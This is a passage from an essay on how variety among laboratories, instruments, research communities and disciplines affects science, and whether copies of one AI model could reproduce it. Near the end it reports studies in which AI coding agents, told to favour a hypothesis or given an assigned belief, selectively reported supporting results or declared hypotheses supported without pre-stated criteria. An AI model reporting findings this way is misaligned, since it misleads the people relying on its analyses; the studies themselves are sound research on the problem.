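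Creating the variety inside one laboratory would be much cheaper, and researchers have tried. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, had six laboratories each test 64 mice, varying the animals' ages and cage furnishings in one version of the experiment and keeping them constant in the other. The variation helped slightly, but far too little to account for the differences between laboratories. Another six-laboratory study, *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, gave each laboratory a mixture of mice from several breeders, but the laboratories agreed no better. For most measurements, the testing laboratory affected the results more than the breeding site did.

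Laboratories differ in many ways that nobody has thought of, so scientists can't deliberately vary all of them in an experiment. Crabbe warned that if every laboratory adopts the same standard conditions, all of them may miss a gene whose effect doesn't show under those conditions, or waste years on an effect that appears only under them.

### Pictures and counts

Equipment can also influence which questions a group asks and what it accepts as an answer. The historian Peter Galison gives the best-known account of this in *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of the instruments of particle physics.

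Galison describes two traditions in physics. Physicists in the image tradition photographed the visible trails that particles leave in cloud chambers and, later, bubble chambers, or recorded the tracks directly in thick photographic emulsions. They hoped for a "golden event", one picture clear enough to settle a question by itself. In 1964, physicists at Brookhaven in New York announced a new particle, the omega-minus, based on a single bubble-chamber photograph.

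Physicists in the logic tradition wanted counts, so they wired electronic counters together to respond only if, say, the first and third fired and the second did not. A stray particle could cause one such response, but thousands of them, compared with the number that chance would produce, can make a very strong case. The team that discovered the antiproton in 1955 used counters. Photographic emulsions then showed antiprotons being destroyed as they met ordinary matter, in more detail than the counters could have shown.

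Physicists who used photographs and those who used counters each had reasonable complaints about the other's method. A photograph keeps everything that left a trail, including things nobody was looking for, but a single strange picture might be a fluke. Counters can collect enough events to reveal a tiny effect, but the experimenter has to decide in advance which combinations of signals to record, and the rest are lost. Physicists can therefore study one odd event in a photograph, but would more naturally use counters to measure how often something happens. The two methods also required different skills. People who had learned to read tracks in a cloud chamber could move on to emulsions or bubble chambers, and they taught their students to do the same, so the traditions survived several changes of equipment.

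The division between pictures and counts was never complete. Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini used counters to trigger a cloud chamber in the early 1930s, and by the 1980s large electronic detectors were producing pictures as well as counts. The philosopher Kent Staley has objected that Galison makes the contrast too sharp, because physicists who worked with pictures also depended on statistics. He is probably right that nobody argued from pictures alone, but his objection is about how physicists justified their conclusions. A counter and a camera still record different things, so a group with only one of them will miss some of what the other would have recorded.

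### When robots run the experiments

The worm laboratories tried an automatic machine, which should keep the experimenter's smell and clumsy handling from affecting the results. Their "lifespan machine" is a flatbed scanner that photographs dishes of worms every hour, with software that records a worm as dead when it stops moving. Driscoll and colleagues report that its results agreed across laboratories, but some differed from the results people got by hand.

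A dye called thioflavin T had been the programme's most successful compound in the manual tests, where it lengthened life in five of the six strains that received it, but it did not do so in the scanner tests. The dye is sensitive to light, and the scanner shines a light on it every hour. The benefit came back when the researchers fitted a filter that blocked blue light. A second compound, alpha-ketoglutarate, also lengthened life in the manual tests but not on the scanners, and the reason is unknown.

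If every worm laboratory had used only that scanner, they would all have concluded that thioflavin T was useless, and their agreement would have looked like excellent replication. They found the mistake only because they had also taken the measurements by hand.

The scanner also takes hourly photographs, which record when worms die much more precisely than people checking with platinum wires every other day. This lets researchers study whether a drug postpones the start of ageing or changes its course, which they could not do with the manual checks. The programme now uses manual tests to find promising drugs and the scanners to study the best ones. This division is close to what one would expect from Galison's history, with each instrument used for the question it suits.

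In an autonomous laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and a program uses the results to choose the next ones. An early example was the A-Lab in Berkeley, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). It mixed and heated powders, used X-rays to identify what it had made and adjusted its recipes. In 17 days it reportedly made most of the nearly sixty compounds on its list. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and many of the supposedly new compounds were disordered versions of known ones. The flaw in the analysis affected many results, as one would expect when a laboratory uses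 the same procedure to assess every sample.

By 2026, general-purpose language models were directing laboratories of this kind. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected its model to the robots of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins in a test tube, using the machinery of broken-open cells. The model designed the mixtures, the robots tested more than 36,000 of them, and the cost of the protein fell by 40%. People still prepared the reagents and loaded the machines. The project involved one protein, one type of reaction and a clear number to improve, so it resembles the problems on which copies of a model already do well. Hou and colleagues' interviews suggest that people still do most of the bench work that changes from day to day.

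For *Delocalized, asynchronous, closed-loop discovery of organic laser emitters* (2024), Strieth-Kalthoff, Hao and colleagues linked automated equipment at laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Illinois, Glasgow and Fukuoka to make and test molecules for lasers. Software shared the results between the sites and proposed what to try next. The team found 21 molecules that performed as well as the best available. The sites had different equipment and did different parts of the job, so together they could make things that no single site could have made. But the project didn't test whether the sites would have disagreed about the same molecule.

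Copies of an AI model could fairly easily get variety from laboratories like these. If one copy ran a laboratory in Glasgow and another ran one in Fukuoka, their water, suppliers and machines would differ even if nobody planned it, so the copies would get different data despite having identical weights. If one had a camera and the other a counter, they might also come to ask different questions.

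A company that builds its own laboratories has good reasons to make them identical, since identical facilities are cheaper to build and repair, and a procedure that works in one will work in the next. But identical laboratories would share errors, just as identical robot arms would. In the stroke example, b was typically 10 points and the chance error 8. If two copies repeat that experiment in the same laboratory, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.61. By the formula for the effective number, a million such repeats are worth no more than 1.6 experiments in separate laboratories. Using identical buildings in different cities would do better, since the three-city trial shows that matched laboratories can still differ, but this advantage shrinks as engineers make the laboratories more alike.

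The failed attempts to create variety inside a single mouse laboratory suggest that telling the copies to vary the temperature or the supplier would help only a little, because a program that varies the conditions will vary the ones its designers listed. Buying machines from several manufacturers, or repeating a sample of the experiments in a university laboratory where people still work by hand, would add differences that nobody had to think of. Voelkl and colleagues' results suggest that even one such laboratory could help a lot.

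When two laboratories get different results, someone has to decide whether one of them made a mistake or both results are real. Copies of an AI model with the same weights may all dismiss the odd result. If they investigate, they should be able to find a difference such as stirring versus shaking within minutes by comparing their robots' logs, but the logs won't show a factor that no sensor recorded.

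## What happens when research communities develop apart?

Mathematicians need little equipment, so differences in facilities can't explain much of the variety in their work. Yet by the 1980s, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different subjects. Politics had kept them apart for most of the century, and the collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly brought them into contact. Economists could then measure how far the two communities had diverged, and what happened when one gained access to the other's ideas.

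### Seventy years apart

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) describes how the Soviet government restricted contact with the West between 1922 and 1992, more strictly in some periods than in others. Officials opened letters to and from abroad, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish in foreign journals. In the late 1940s, the secret police investigated one professor because an American reader had written to him about a paper. After Victor Kac left the Soviet Union in 1977, he and his old supervisor, who had stayed, published their joint work under Italian pseudonyms to avoid asking for permission. Even at the end of the Soviet period, Moscow's international exchange had only 16 telephone circuits to the United States.

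The Luzin affair of 1936 did much to isolate Soviet mathematicians from colleagues abroad. The newspaper *Pravda* ran a series of articles attacking Nikolai Luzin, a mathematician at Moscow State University. One charge was that he saved his main results for foreign journals. Stalin eventually spared his life, but after the affair Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian.

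Borjas and Doran compared what Soviet and American mathematicians published between 1984 and 1989. Americans wrote about three times as many papers, so if both groups had had the same interests, each field would have had about 0.33 Soviet papers for every American one. The actual ratio was 1.4 in integral equations, more than four times the expected figure, and 0.06 in statistics, less than a fifth of it. The two most popular Soviet fields both concerned differential equations, while the two most popular American ones were statistics and operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. The two groups still had many interests in common, and quantum theory ranked third in both countries.

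### Founders, money and fear

Borjas and Doran think the differences came mainly from who happened to work where. Andrey Kolmogorov began producing important results on probability in the 1930s and attracted talented students to Moscow for the next four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, arrived in the 1950s as a teenage prodigy and later founded symplectic topology. In the 1980s, Soviet mathematicians were still unusually active in the areas these two had developed. In the United States, John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard developed key ideas about the topology of manifolds, which are curved spaces of any number of dimensions. Their students and collaborators built a body of work that had no Soviet equivalent.

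Pólya's urn, a mathematical model, illustrates how much one early teacher can matter. Suppose a community starts with one geometer and one probabilist. Each new student picks a teacher at random from everyone already there, learns that teacher's subject and becomes a teacher too. After many students, the share of geometers settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Two such communities with no contact end up 33 percentage points apart on average. If each starts with ten geometers and ten probabilists, the average gap is only about 12 points, because no single teacher's early success has much effect.

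A little contact closes the gap surprisingly slowly. For two established communities of equal size,

share of the gap that remains = g^(−2q)

where g is how many times larger each community has grown and q is the proportion of students who pick a teacher from the other one. If one student in twenty does so, about 63% of the gap will remain on average after both communities have grown a hundredfold. If half of them do, only 1% will.

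The model shows only that the chance appearance of founders could have produced lasting differences. Borjas and Doran tell the stories of a few famous founders but do not test whether this happened. A fair test would also require counting the brilliant mathematicians who never founded a school, and checking whether Kolmogorov succeeded partly because Moscow was already a good place for his subject.

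Other differences came from funding and possibly politics, rather than from founders. Soviet funding was scarce for fields that needed equipment, which helps explain why computer science lagged. Statistics needs little equipment, and the Soviet Union had many people with the right background, since probability was its fourth most popular field. But Lawrence Shepp, an American mathematician who had been in touch with Soviet colleagues since 1964, told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous because it meant working with sensitive data. If he was right, fear kept many capable people out of the field.

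### What contact was worth

Around 1990, Soviet mathematicians began to visit the United States in large numbers. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. "You just have a totally fresh set of insights and results," Diaconis told the *New York Times*.

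Over the following years, 336 established Soviet mathematicians settled in the United States. They went on to publish about four times as many papers as the average American mathematician. Borjas and Doran studied how their arrival affected 29,392 American mathematicians. They divided mathematics into 63 fields and calculated how closely each American's mix of fields before 1990 matched the Soviet mix. Americans with a close match could learn the most from the newcomers but also had to compete with them.

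Competition mattered more. An American mathematician whose mix of fields matched the Soviet one perfectly would have published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose mix was unrelated to it. The average American published 6.8 papers in that period. The Americans with the most Soviet-like interests also produced fewer highly cited papers, and the younger ones were much more likely to stop publishing. Those who wrote papers with an émigré saw neither a fall nor a rise in their highly cited work, but they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with, so working with an émigré may not be what protected them.

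To see what happened to the total, Borjas and Doran forecast each American's output from how mathematicians' productivity had changed with experience before 1992.

| Group | Forecast papers per year, 1992–1999 | Actual papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans with the most Soviet-like interests | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter with the least Soviet-like interests | 901 | 1,253 |
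| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The émigrés roughly made up for what the Americans lost. According to a longer forecast, up to 2008, the actual total was 284 papers a year higher than it would have been without the influx, but that difference could be due to chance.

Seventy years of separate Soviet thinking may have had some value for American mathematics, but the field had little room to grow when the Soviet mathematicians arrived. The number of university posts hardly changed in the early 1990s, and federal money for mathematical research fell slightly. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help pay for the newcomers, and all of them refused. When posts and journal pages are nearly fixed, a new person's paper mostly replaces somebody else's, however original it is. Total citations were about 4%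 above the forecast, a difference that could be due to chance. Borjas and Doran see a plausible but weak case that the theorems America gained were slightly more numerous and slightly more interesting than the ones it lost.

The American researchers best able to use Soviet ideas were also those whose jobs were most at risk from Soviet competition. Americans in other fields were safer but had less use for the ideas. In the ten fields that Americans dominated most, only 5% of references were to papers in Soviet-dominated fields. A research community can therefore contain much variety that most of its members cannot use.

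We can't tell from any of this whether the isolation was worthwhile, because we don't know what the same mathematicians would have done if they had been in contact all along. They would have avoided some wasted effort, but more of them might have worked on the same problems.

### What the émigrés carried with them

Scientific societies and the US government had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, so much of the work was available in English, but Americans often did not read it. In January 1962, NASA announced that a satellite had detected a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had detected the same belt in 1959, and translations of the Soviet reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961.

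The economist Ina Ganguli tested whether people carry ideas that papers alone do not. In *Immigration and Ideas* (Ganguli, 2015), she found that Americans cited Soviet-era work more in the cities and fields where Russian scientists had settled. She also paired papers by scientists who later emigrated with similar papers by scientists who did not. After an author moved to the United States, American citations to that author's old papers rose relative to the matching ones. In an earlier draft, *Immigration & Ideas* (Ganguli, 2012), she describes this rise as small and lasting only a few years. She excluded citations by the émigrés themselves and by anyone writing with a Russian co-author, so the rise came from other people. It was larger in chemistry and the life sciences than in physics and mathematics.

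The papers that gained the most citations were already influential, or had already appeared in translated or international journals. *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?* (Ganguli, 2014) suggests that the émigrés passed on tacit knowledge face to face, which made their written work more useful. A simpler explanation is that people read a paper when its author works nearby. Either way, the émigrés seem to have done more to draw attention to published work than to reveal hidden work. Citations would miss some of what they revealed, though, because an American who learned an idea in conversation might never cite the Russian paper it came from.

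### Monkeys with names

Japanese research on monkeys also developed somewhat separately from Western research, and this affected what scientists observed. In 1948, Kinji Imanishi of Kyoto University and two students, Shunzo Kawamura and Junichiro Itani, were studying half-wild horses when they came across a group of wild monkeys. In the research that followed, the scientists gave each monkey a nickname so they could recognise it as an individual, and they kept studying the same monkeys for decades (Hirata and colleagues, 2001, *Sweet potato washing revisited*).

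At the time, many Western scientists studied animal behaviour as instinct, or trained rats to press levers. When Imanishi and his students toured American universities in 1958, some listeners ridiculed them for treating monkeys like people and doubted that anyone could tell so many apart. But the group had already made discoveries by naming the monkeys and following them for years. Kawamura found that a daughter ranks just below her mother and that a younger sister ranks above an older one, which he could not have learned without telling individuals apart. On the island of Koshima, researchers watched the habit of washing sweet potatoes spread from one young female to her playmates and her mother. Masao Kawai, another of Imanishi's followers, documented this in detail in 1965, and the group took it as evidence that monkeys have a simple kind of culture.

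Western critics sometimes raised questions that the Japanese researchers had not asked. In 1992 the psychologist Bennett Galef argued that each monkey could have learned to wash potatoes by itself, especially if the people feeding them favoured the monkeys that washed. A woman who had fed the monkeys in the early years replied that she had served the dominant animals first, and the older males among them never learned to wash. The dispute led people to look more carefully at how the habit spread.

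### Was it Japanese culture?

A popular explanation is that Buddhism draws no sharp line between people and animals, so Japanese scientists had fewer qualms about treating monkeys as individuals with families and histories. Itani gave Japanese culture some of the credit, and it probably helps explain why the approach met less resistance in Kyoto than in America.

But culture can't be the whole explanation, because other Japanese scientists worked quite differently. A group in Osaka modelled much of its work on the experiments of the American psychologist Harry Harlow, and the medical school in Tokyo did biomedical research on monkeys. Naming animals wasn't peculiar to Japan either. *Naming the Ethological Subject* (2016) traces the practice among scientists back to the late nineteenth century, when they named research animals for various ordinary reasons, such as telling them apart in the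 field. *Wildlife agencies* (Rees, 2017) links the portrayal of animals as characters with their own histories to the methods of fieldwork. On that view, people of any religion who watch the same animals for years will come to see them as individuals.

Geography helped too, because Japan has native wild monkeys that researchers could return to every year, while Europe and North America have none. Kyoto also had foreign influences. Juichi Yamagiwa, a primatologist who became president of Kyoto University, counts the Swedish explorer Sven Hedin among the early ones.

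Local teaching better explains why the style lasted in Kyoto in particular. Yamagiwa recalls that a teacher advised him to describe events as if he were a monkey in the group, because monkeys cannot write their own records. Students taught this way went on to ask different questions. *Interaction studies in Japanese primatology* (Nakamura, 2009) describes a small group that Itani called the "Interaction School". The usual Western approach breaks a social encounter into separate acts, such as one monkey grooming another. The Kyoto group thought an encounter could only be understood as a whole, because each animal keeps adjusting to what the other has just done.

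Much of this work appeared only in Japanese, so language limited contact much as censorship had in the Soviet case. Nakamura says Itani stressed ancestry's importance in shaping primate societies more than fifteen years before Western critics raised the same point. Nakamura admires this tradition and may see it as more distinct than it was. He notes that another primatologist, William McGrew, emphasizes the links between Japanese and Western research more than he does.

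The distinctive style has since faded. Through contact with the Kyoto researchers, Western scientists widely adopted the most obviously useful part of their approach, the practice of following known individuals for years. But contact also put the rest of the approach at risk. Nakamura explains that Japanese universities now value papers in English-language journals more highly, so young researchers avoid methods that those journals are less likely to accept.

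### Could groups of AI copies grow apart?

In both cases a small group started out in its own direction, taught its students to continue, and had little contact with people who worked differently. A company could arrange much of this for two groups of AI copies by giving them different first problems, letting each new copy read only its own group's papers and notes, and blocking messages between the groups. It could also imitate Soviet restrictions by, for example, forbidding one group to use statistics so that it would have to look for other methods.

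The copies' shared training would not rule this out. Soviet and Western mathematicians also started from much the same literature in 1922.

However, Kolmogorov and Milnor differed in talent and taste as well as in their first problems. Copies of one model have the same inclinations, which would keep drawing separate groups back towards the same ideas. Suppose that, in the urn model, one new copy in ten ignores its group and chooses a subject according to the preferences that all the copies share. The gap between the groups then shrinks as fast as if one copy in twenty were learning from the other group. Even perfect isolation would not keep such groups apart indefinitely. Nobody knows whether the real proportion is one in ten or nine in ten. Fine-tuning each group on its own work might weaken this effect by changing the copies' inclinations.

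Separation would harm copies' research less than it harmed people's. Two groups would sometimes make the same discovery twice, as happened with the radiation belt, but this would waste computing time rather than human careers. Copies could also read everything the other group had written once the company let them, though they would still have to recognise which parts were useful. Ganguli's results suggest that it would help to move a few experienced copies, with their notes, into the other group to work on its problems.

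The company would then have to decide how to divide its computing budget. If it gave the whole budget to the group with the better recent results, it could lose the other group's approach soon after discovering it, much as Kyoto's style faded once everyone had to satisfy the same journals. Unlike American universities in the 1990s, the company could set aside enough computing power for both groups to continue.

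## Does disciplinary training lead researchers to different conclusions?

Soviet and American mathematicians differed mainly in which problems they worked on. Sociologists, economists and political scientists often work on the same problem, but their training gives them different methods. If those methods lead to different answers, a company could try to get similar variety from copies of an AI model by telling one copy to work as an economist and another as a sociologist.

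The best evidence on how much analysts differ comes from many-analyst studies, in which many teams separately answer one question from the same data. Because the data are the same, any disagreement between teams must come from the analysts' choices, such as which cases to leave out, how to measure a vague concept or which other variables to adjust for.

### Red cards and welfare states

In *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same football records to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The median estimate was that a dark-skinned player's odds of a red card were 31% higher than a light-skinned player's, but estimates ranged from 11% lower to almost three times as high. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not.

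Peers' ratings of the quality of the analyses did not account for the differences between teams, according to the summary in RealKM's *2018's top 100 journal articles* (2019). Silberzahn and colleagues conclude that even honest experts may find such variation hard to avoid. It also occurs outside football. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the scans in the same way, and this affected their conclusions.

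In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) chose a vaguer question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same immigration figures for 31 mostly rich countries and the same opinion surveys, taken there between 1985 and 2016. The teams first reproduced part of an earlier study that had found no general effect, then submitted plans for their own analyses before running them. Everyone who finished would become a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to be published.

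The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Just over half showed no statistically significant effect, about a quarter showed that immigration reduced support for social policies, and 17% showed that it increased support. The teams also differed in their written conclusions, which numbered 89 because some teams drew separate conclusions about the size of the immigrant population and the yearly flow of newcomers. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these conclusions, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

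*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one. The surveys covered six areas of policy, and the teams could measure immigration in at least two ways. If one team finds no link between yearly arrivals and support for pensions, and another finds that a large immigrant population reduces support for housing aid, their results don't contradict each other. *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) answers that the study was meant to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Some of the spread comes from teams interpreting the hypothesis differently, but researchers also have to interpret hypotheses in their ordinary work.

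### How much did a team's background explain?

To find out why the estimates differed, Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 choices that at least three teams had made and surveyed the researchers about their expertise and opinions. These choices explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. Teams with more expertise in statistics or in the topic did not get noticeably different results from the others.

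That survey measured skill and opinion, and the best figure for discipline comes from a later analysis of the same data. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examined each team's mix of disciplines along with its political views, statistical skill, experience and size. Together, these accounted for only about 7% of the variation, so discipline alone could account for at most that much.

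These percentages slightly understate the importance of background, because each team reported about 18 estimates on average, and a team's training cannot explain why its own estimates differ. But even when Breznau and colleagues looked only at differences between teams, 82% of the variation was still unexplained.

Much of the variation in how researchers analyze data has no known source in their training. Breznau and colleagues suspect that it comes from hundreds of decisions so small that researchers don't notice making them. Some of these may be stable habits picked up from a supervisor. Others may be closer to accidents, which the same person would decide differently a month later. A many-analyst study can't separate the two, because each team does the task only once. If a team's second result would differ from its first as much as it differs from another team's, much of this variation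 is noise, and a company could get something similar from copies of one model by raising the sampling temperature.

### Do political views explain it?

Nate Breznau, who led the original many-analyst study, and George Borjas thought that opinions about immigration mattered more than that study had found. Before the teams saw the data, the organisers had asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration. On a standardised scale, the average estimate was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams, where a positive number means that more immigration went with more support for social policies. This small gap of 0.033 grew to 0.085 after they adjusted for discipline and the other characteristics, which is large compared with the usual spread between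 estimates.

They traced about two-thirds of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices, including which countries to cover and whether to measure the immigrant population or its yearly change. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive. Other participants, who saw descriptions of the analyses but not their results, rated both groups' designs below those of moderate teams.

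Borjas and Breznau argue that the original study missed this because it adjusted for the teams' methods. If researchers' opinions shape which methods they choose, and those methods produce the results, adjusting for the methods hides the effect of the opinions.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but disagreed with their conclusion. Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams with the same disciplinary mix. Four teams whose results went against the claimed pattern were each alone in their category, so they effectively dropped out of the analysis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they tried 84 versions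 of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, the original and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau had tried 883 versions and found a significant effect in 88%, though by a looser standard of significance. They have replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking*.

A pattern that depends on how one classifies four teams is weak evidence that opinions drive results, and it is also weak evidence about discipline. The gap became large only after the adjustment for discipline, so a team's discipline must have been related to both its opinions and its estimates in this sample. This could be because disciplines teach different methods and attract people with different politics, but dividing 71 teams into many small categories can also produce such relationships by chance.

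### What training does change

A many-analyst study leaves out much of what a discipline teaches, because the organisers have already chosen the question and the data. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser, who put forward a well-known version of the immigration hypothesis, wanted to explain why social security systems differ between Europe and North America. A researcher could study that with government budgets, records of parliamentary debates or interviews with voters. A historian and an economist would probably start with different sources, but if they are both given the same opinion surveys, they have to work as survey researchers.

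Training also changes which weaknesses people notice in evidence. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested American graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry, and tested some of them again two years later. Some of the everyday problems in the test required students to allow for chance or to notice another possible explanation for an apparent effect. Psychology students became much better at these problems and medical students somewhat better, while law and chemistry students did not improve. This makes sense because psychologists constantly have to ask whether two groups of people differed from the start. Chemists have less need to ask this about their samples, since they can usually buy two of the same compound.

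The study tested students on short problems, not researchers on their own work, and it found that some students reasoned better, which is not the same as reasoning differently. Still, because it followed the same people over time, it is better evidence that training changes how people think than a comparison of established psychologists and chemists would be. It also suggests that variety in training would help most when researchers decide which data to collect and what would make them doubt a result. People trained in different fields may differ on those decisions yet agree once they share a dataset and a method.

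### Twenty copies and twenty teams

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration task to two coding agents, programs that let a language model write and run its own code. The agents were Claude Code, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task 20 times with the same instructions and no memory of earlier runs, so its 20 runs were copies in the sense used here. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the runs with 20 human teams picked at random from the original study.

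| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses run | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Immigration reduces support | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Immigration increases support | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Typical overlap between two analyses | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |

The results of Codex's 20 runs were spread out much like the human teams' results, even though the runs had the same training and differed only by chance. A similar spread among people therefore doesn't prove that they were trained differently.

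Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' methodological diversity and that Claude Code, with about three times as many analyses, exceeded it. But the number of analyses is a poor measure of variety, because one team can run fifty small variations on a single idea. The last row of the table uses a better measure:

overlap = choices that both analyses made ÷ choices that at least one of them made

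Overlap ranges from 0 for two analyses with nothing in common to 1 for two identical analyses. By this measure, Codex's analyses were much more alike than the human teams', while Claude Code's varied about as much as the human teams' did.

The two agents also resembled each other more than they resembled human teams. The typical overlap between a Claude Code analysis and a Codex analysis was 0.55, compared with 0.38 between Claude Code and a human analysis and 0.45 between Codex and a human analysis. Both agents adjusted for national income per person in every analysis, while human teams did so in 8% of theirs. Human teams made 32 choices that neither agent made, such as including Hungary or Poland. The instructions may have caused some of this, because the agents were told to focus on advanced welfare states and national income was listed among the key variables. But if the agents' shared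 habits come from training, using models from two companies would remove only part of what copies of one model have in common.

### Telling a copy what to believe

The easiest way to give a copy an outlook is a persona prompt, which tells it to reason as a person with a stated background or view. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment after telling the agents that they were social scientists who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and who therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. The agents did seem to change their methods. Claude Code, for example, tended to include more countries, but with only 20 runs, no single change could be clearly distinguished from chance.

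An instruction to look for a particular answer had a much greater effect on one agent, Claude Code. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates changed little, but the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. This was mostly because it stopped stating in advance what would count as support. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5.

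*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in almost 5,000 runs, using four language models and three questions, including the one about red cards. Telling a model to search for supporting results changed its conclusions a lot, while telling it that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the most confirmation-seeking one, depending on the question. A separate AI auditor rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs and less than a quarter of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

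Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief alone could have a large effect on a model's conclusions. They gave Claude Code, using the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the immigration question and three others, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, they gave 20 copies one view and 20 the opposite view, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups reached systematically different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between the groups was 0.020, or 72% of the gap Miao and colleagues calculated for human teams with opposing beliefs. They took the human figures from the data Borjas and Breznau had used, so the 72% is only as reliable as that disputed comparison.

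An AI reviewer using another company's model found no major error in 86% of the analyses. When three people with doctoral-level training in statistics judged each of 40 analyses, a majority of the judges passed 78% of them. But when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, removing any real connection with opinions, the two groups still disagreed in the expected direction, though the gap was smaller.

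### Why did an assigned view matter in only one study?

The most likely explanation is that Miao and colleagues gave the agents many chances to react to their results. Each copy worked for ten rounds, running ten analyses in each and using the results to decide what to try next. At the end, it chose one of its hundred analyses to report. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to write a plan before analysing anything, follow it and report every analysis, including those that failed.

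In Miao and colleagues' first round, when the copies had seen no results, the gap between the opposing groups was close to zero. It then grew steadily, and widened again when the copies chose what to report. In one case, two copies found nearly the same small negative link between immigration and support. The copy with anti-immigration views treated it as a consistent finding. The copy with pro-immigration views suspected that other differences between countries had caused it, and decided to look at changes within each country instead. Either response would be reasonable from a human analyst. The bias arose because each copy was more suspicious of results it had been told not to expect.

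Choosing which of 100 results to report can by itself create a large gap between two agents' answers. Suppose each agent runs 100 independent analyses, and all the results follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, roughly the spread Miao and colleagues found for immigration. If one agent reports its highest result and the other its lowest, their answers will differ by about 0.05 on average. The actual gap was 0.020, so the copies favoured what they had been told to believe but did not pick the most extreme result available.

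Nobody has tested this explanation by running both procedures with the same model and the same personas, and the two studies also differed in other ways. Miao and colleagues used a weaker model, told it to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible, and reminded it of its perspective in every round. They also compared two opposite views, which should produce a larger gap than Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison of one view with none.

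Bertran and colleagues' agents could also explore the data freely, but a belief alone had little effect on them. This suggests that seeing the results is not enough for a belief to have much influence. However, the agents did not have to run a hundred analyses and pick one, and nobody kept reminding them what they believed.

### Would an imitated outlook make different mistakes?

Disciplinary training is probably the easiest source of human variety to imitate in copies of a model. Textbooks and published papers cover much of what an economist or a psychologist learns about methods, and language models are trained on many of them. A sentence in a copy's context can specify which of those methods to use, whereas giving it a laboratory or a robot costs money. What researchers learn by apprenticeship, such as which odd results to take seriously, would be harder to supply this way.

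However, these three studies assigned beliefs or goals. None compared a copy working as an economist with one working as a sociologist, so they don't directly show what effect imitating a discipline would have. Most of the variety that comes from assigned beliefs is also not useful. With the shuffled data, any systematic disagreement between the two groups was error that the personas had created.

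Opposing errors of this sort can make a group look more independent than it is. Write each copy's error as

error = c + s + u

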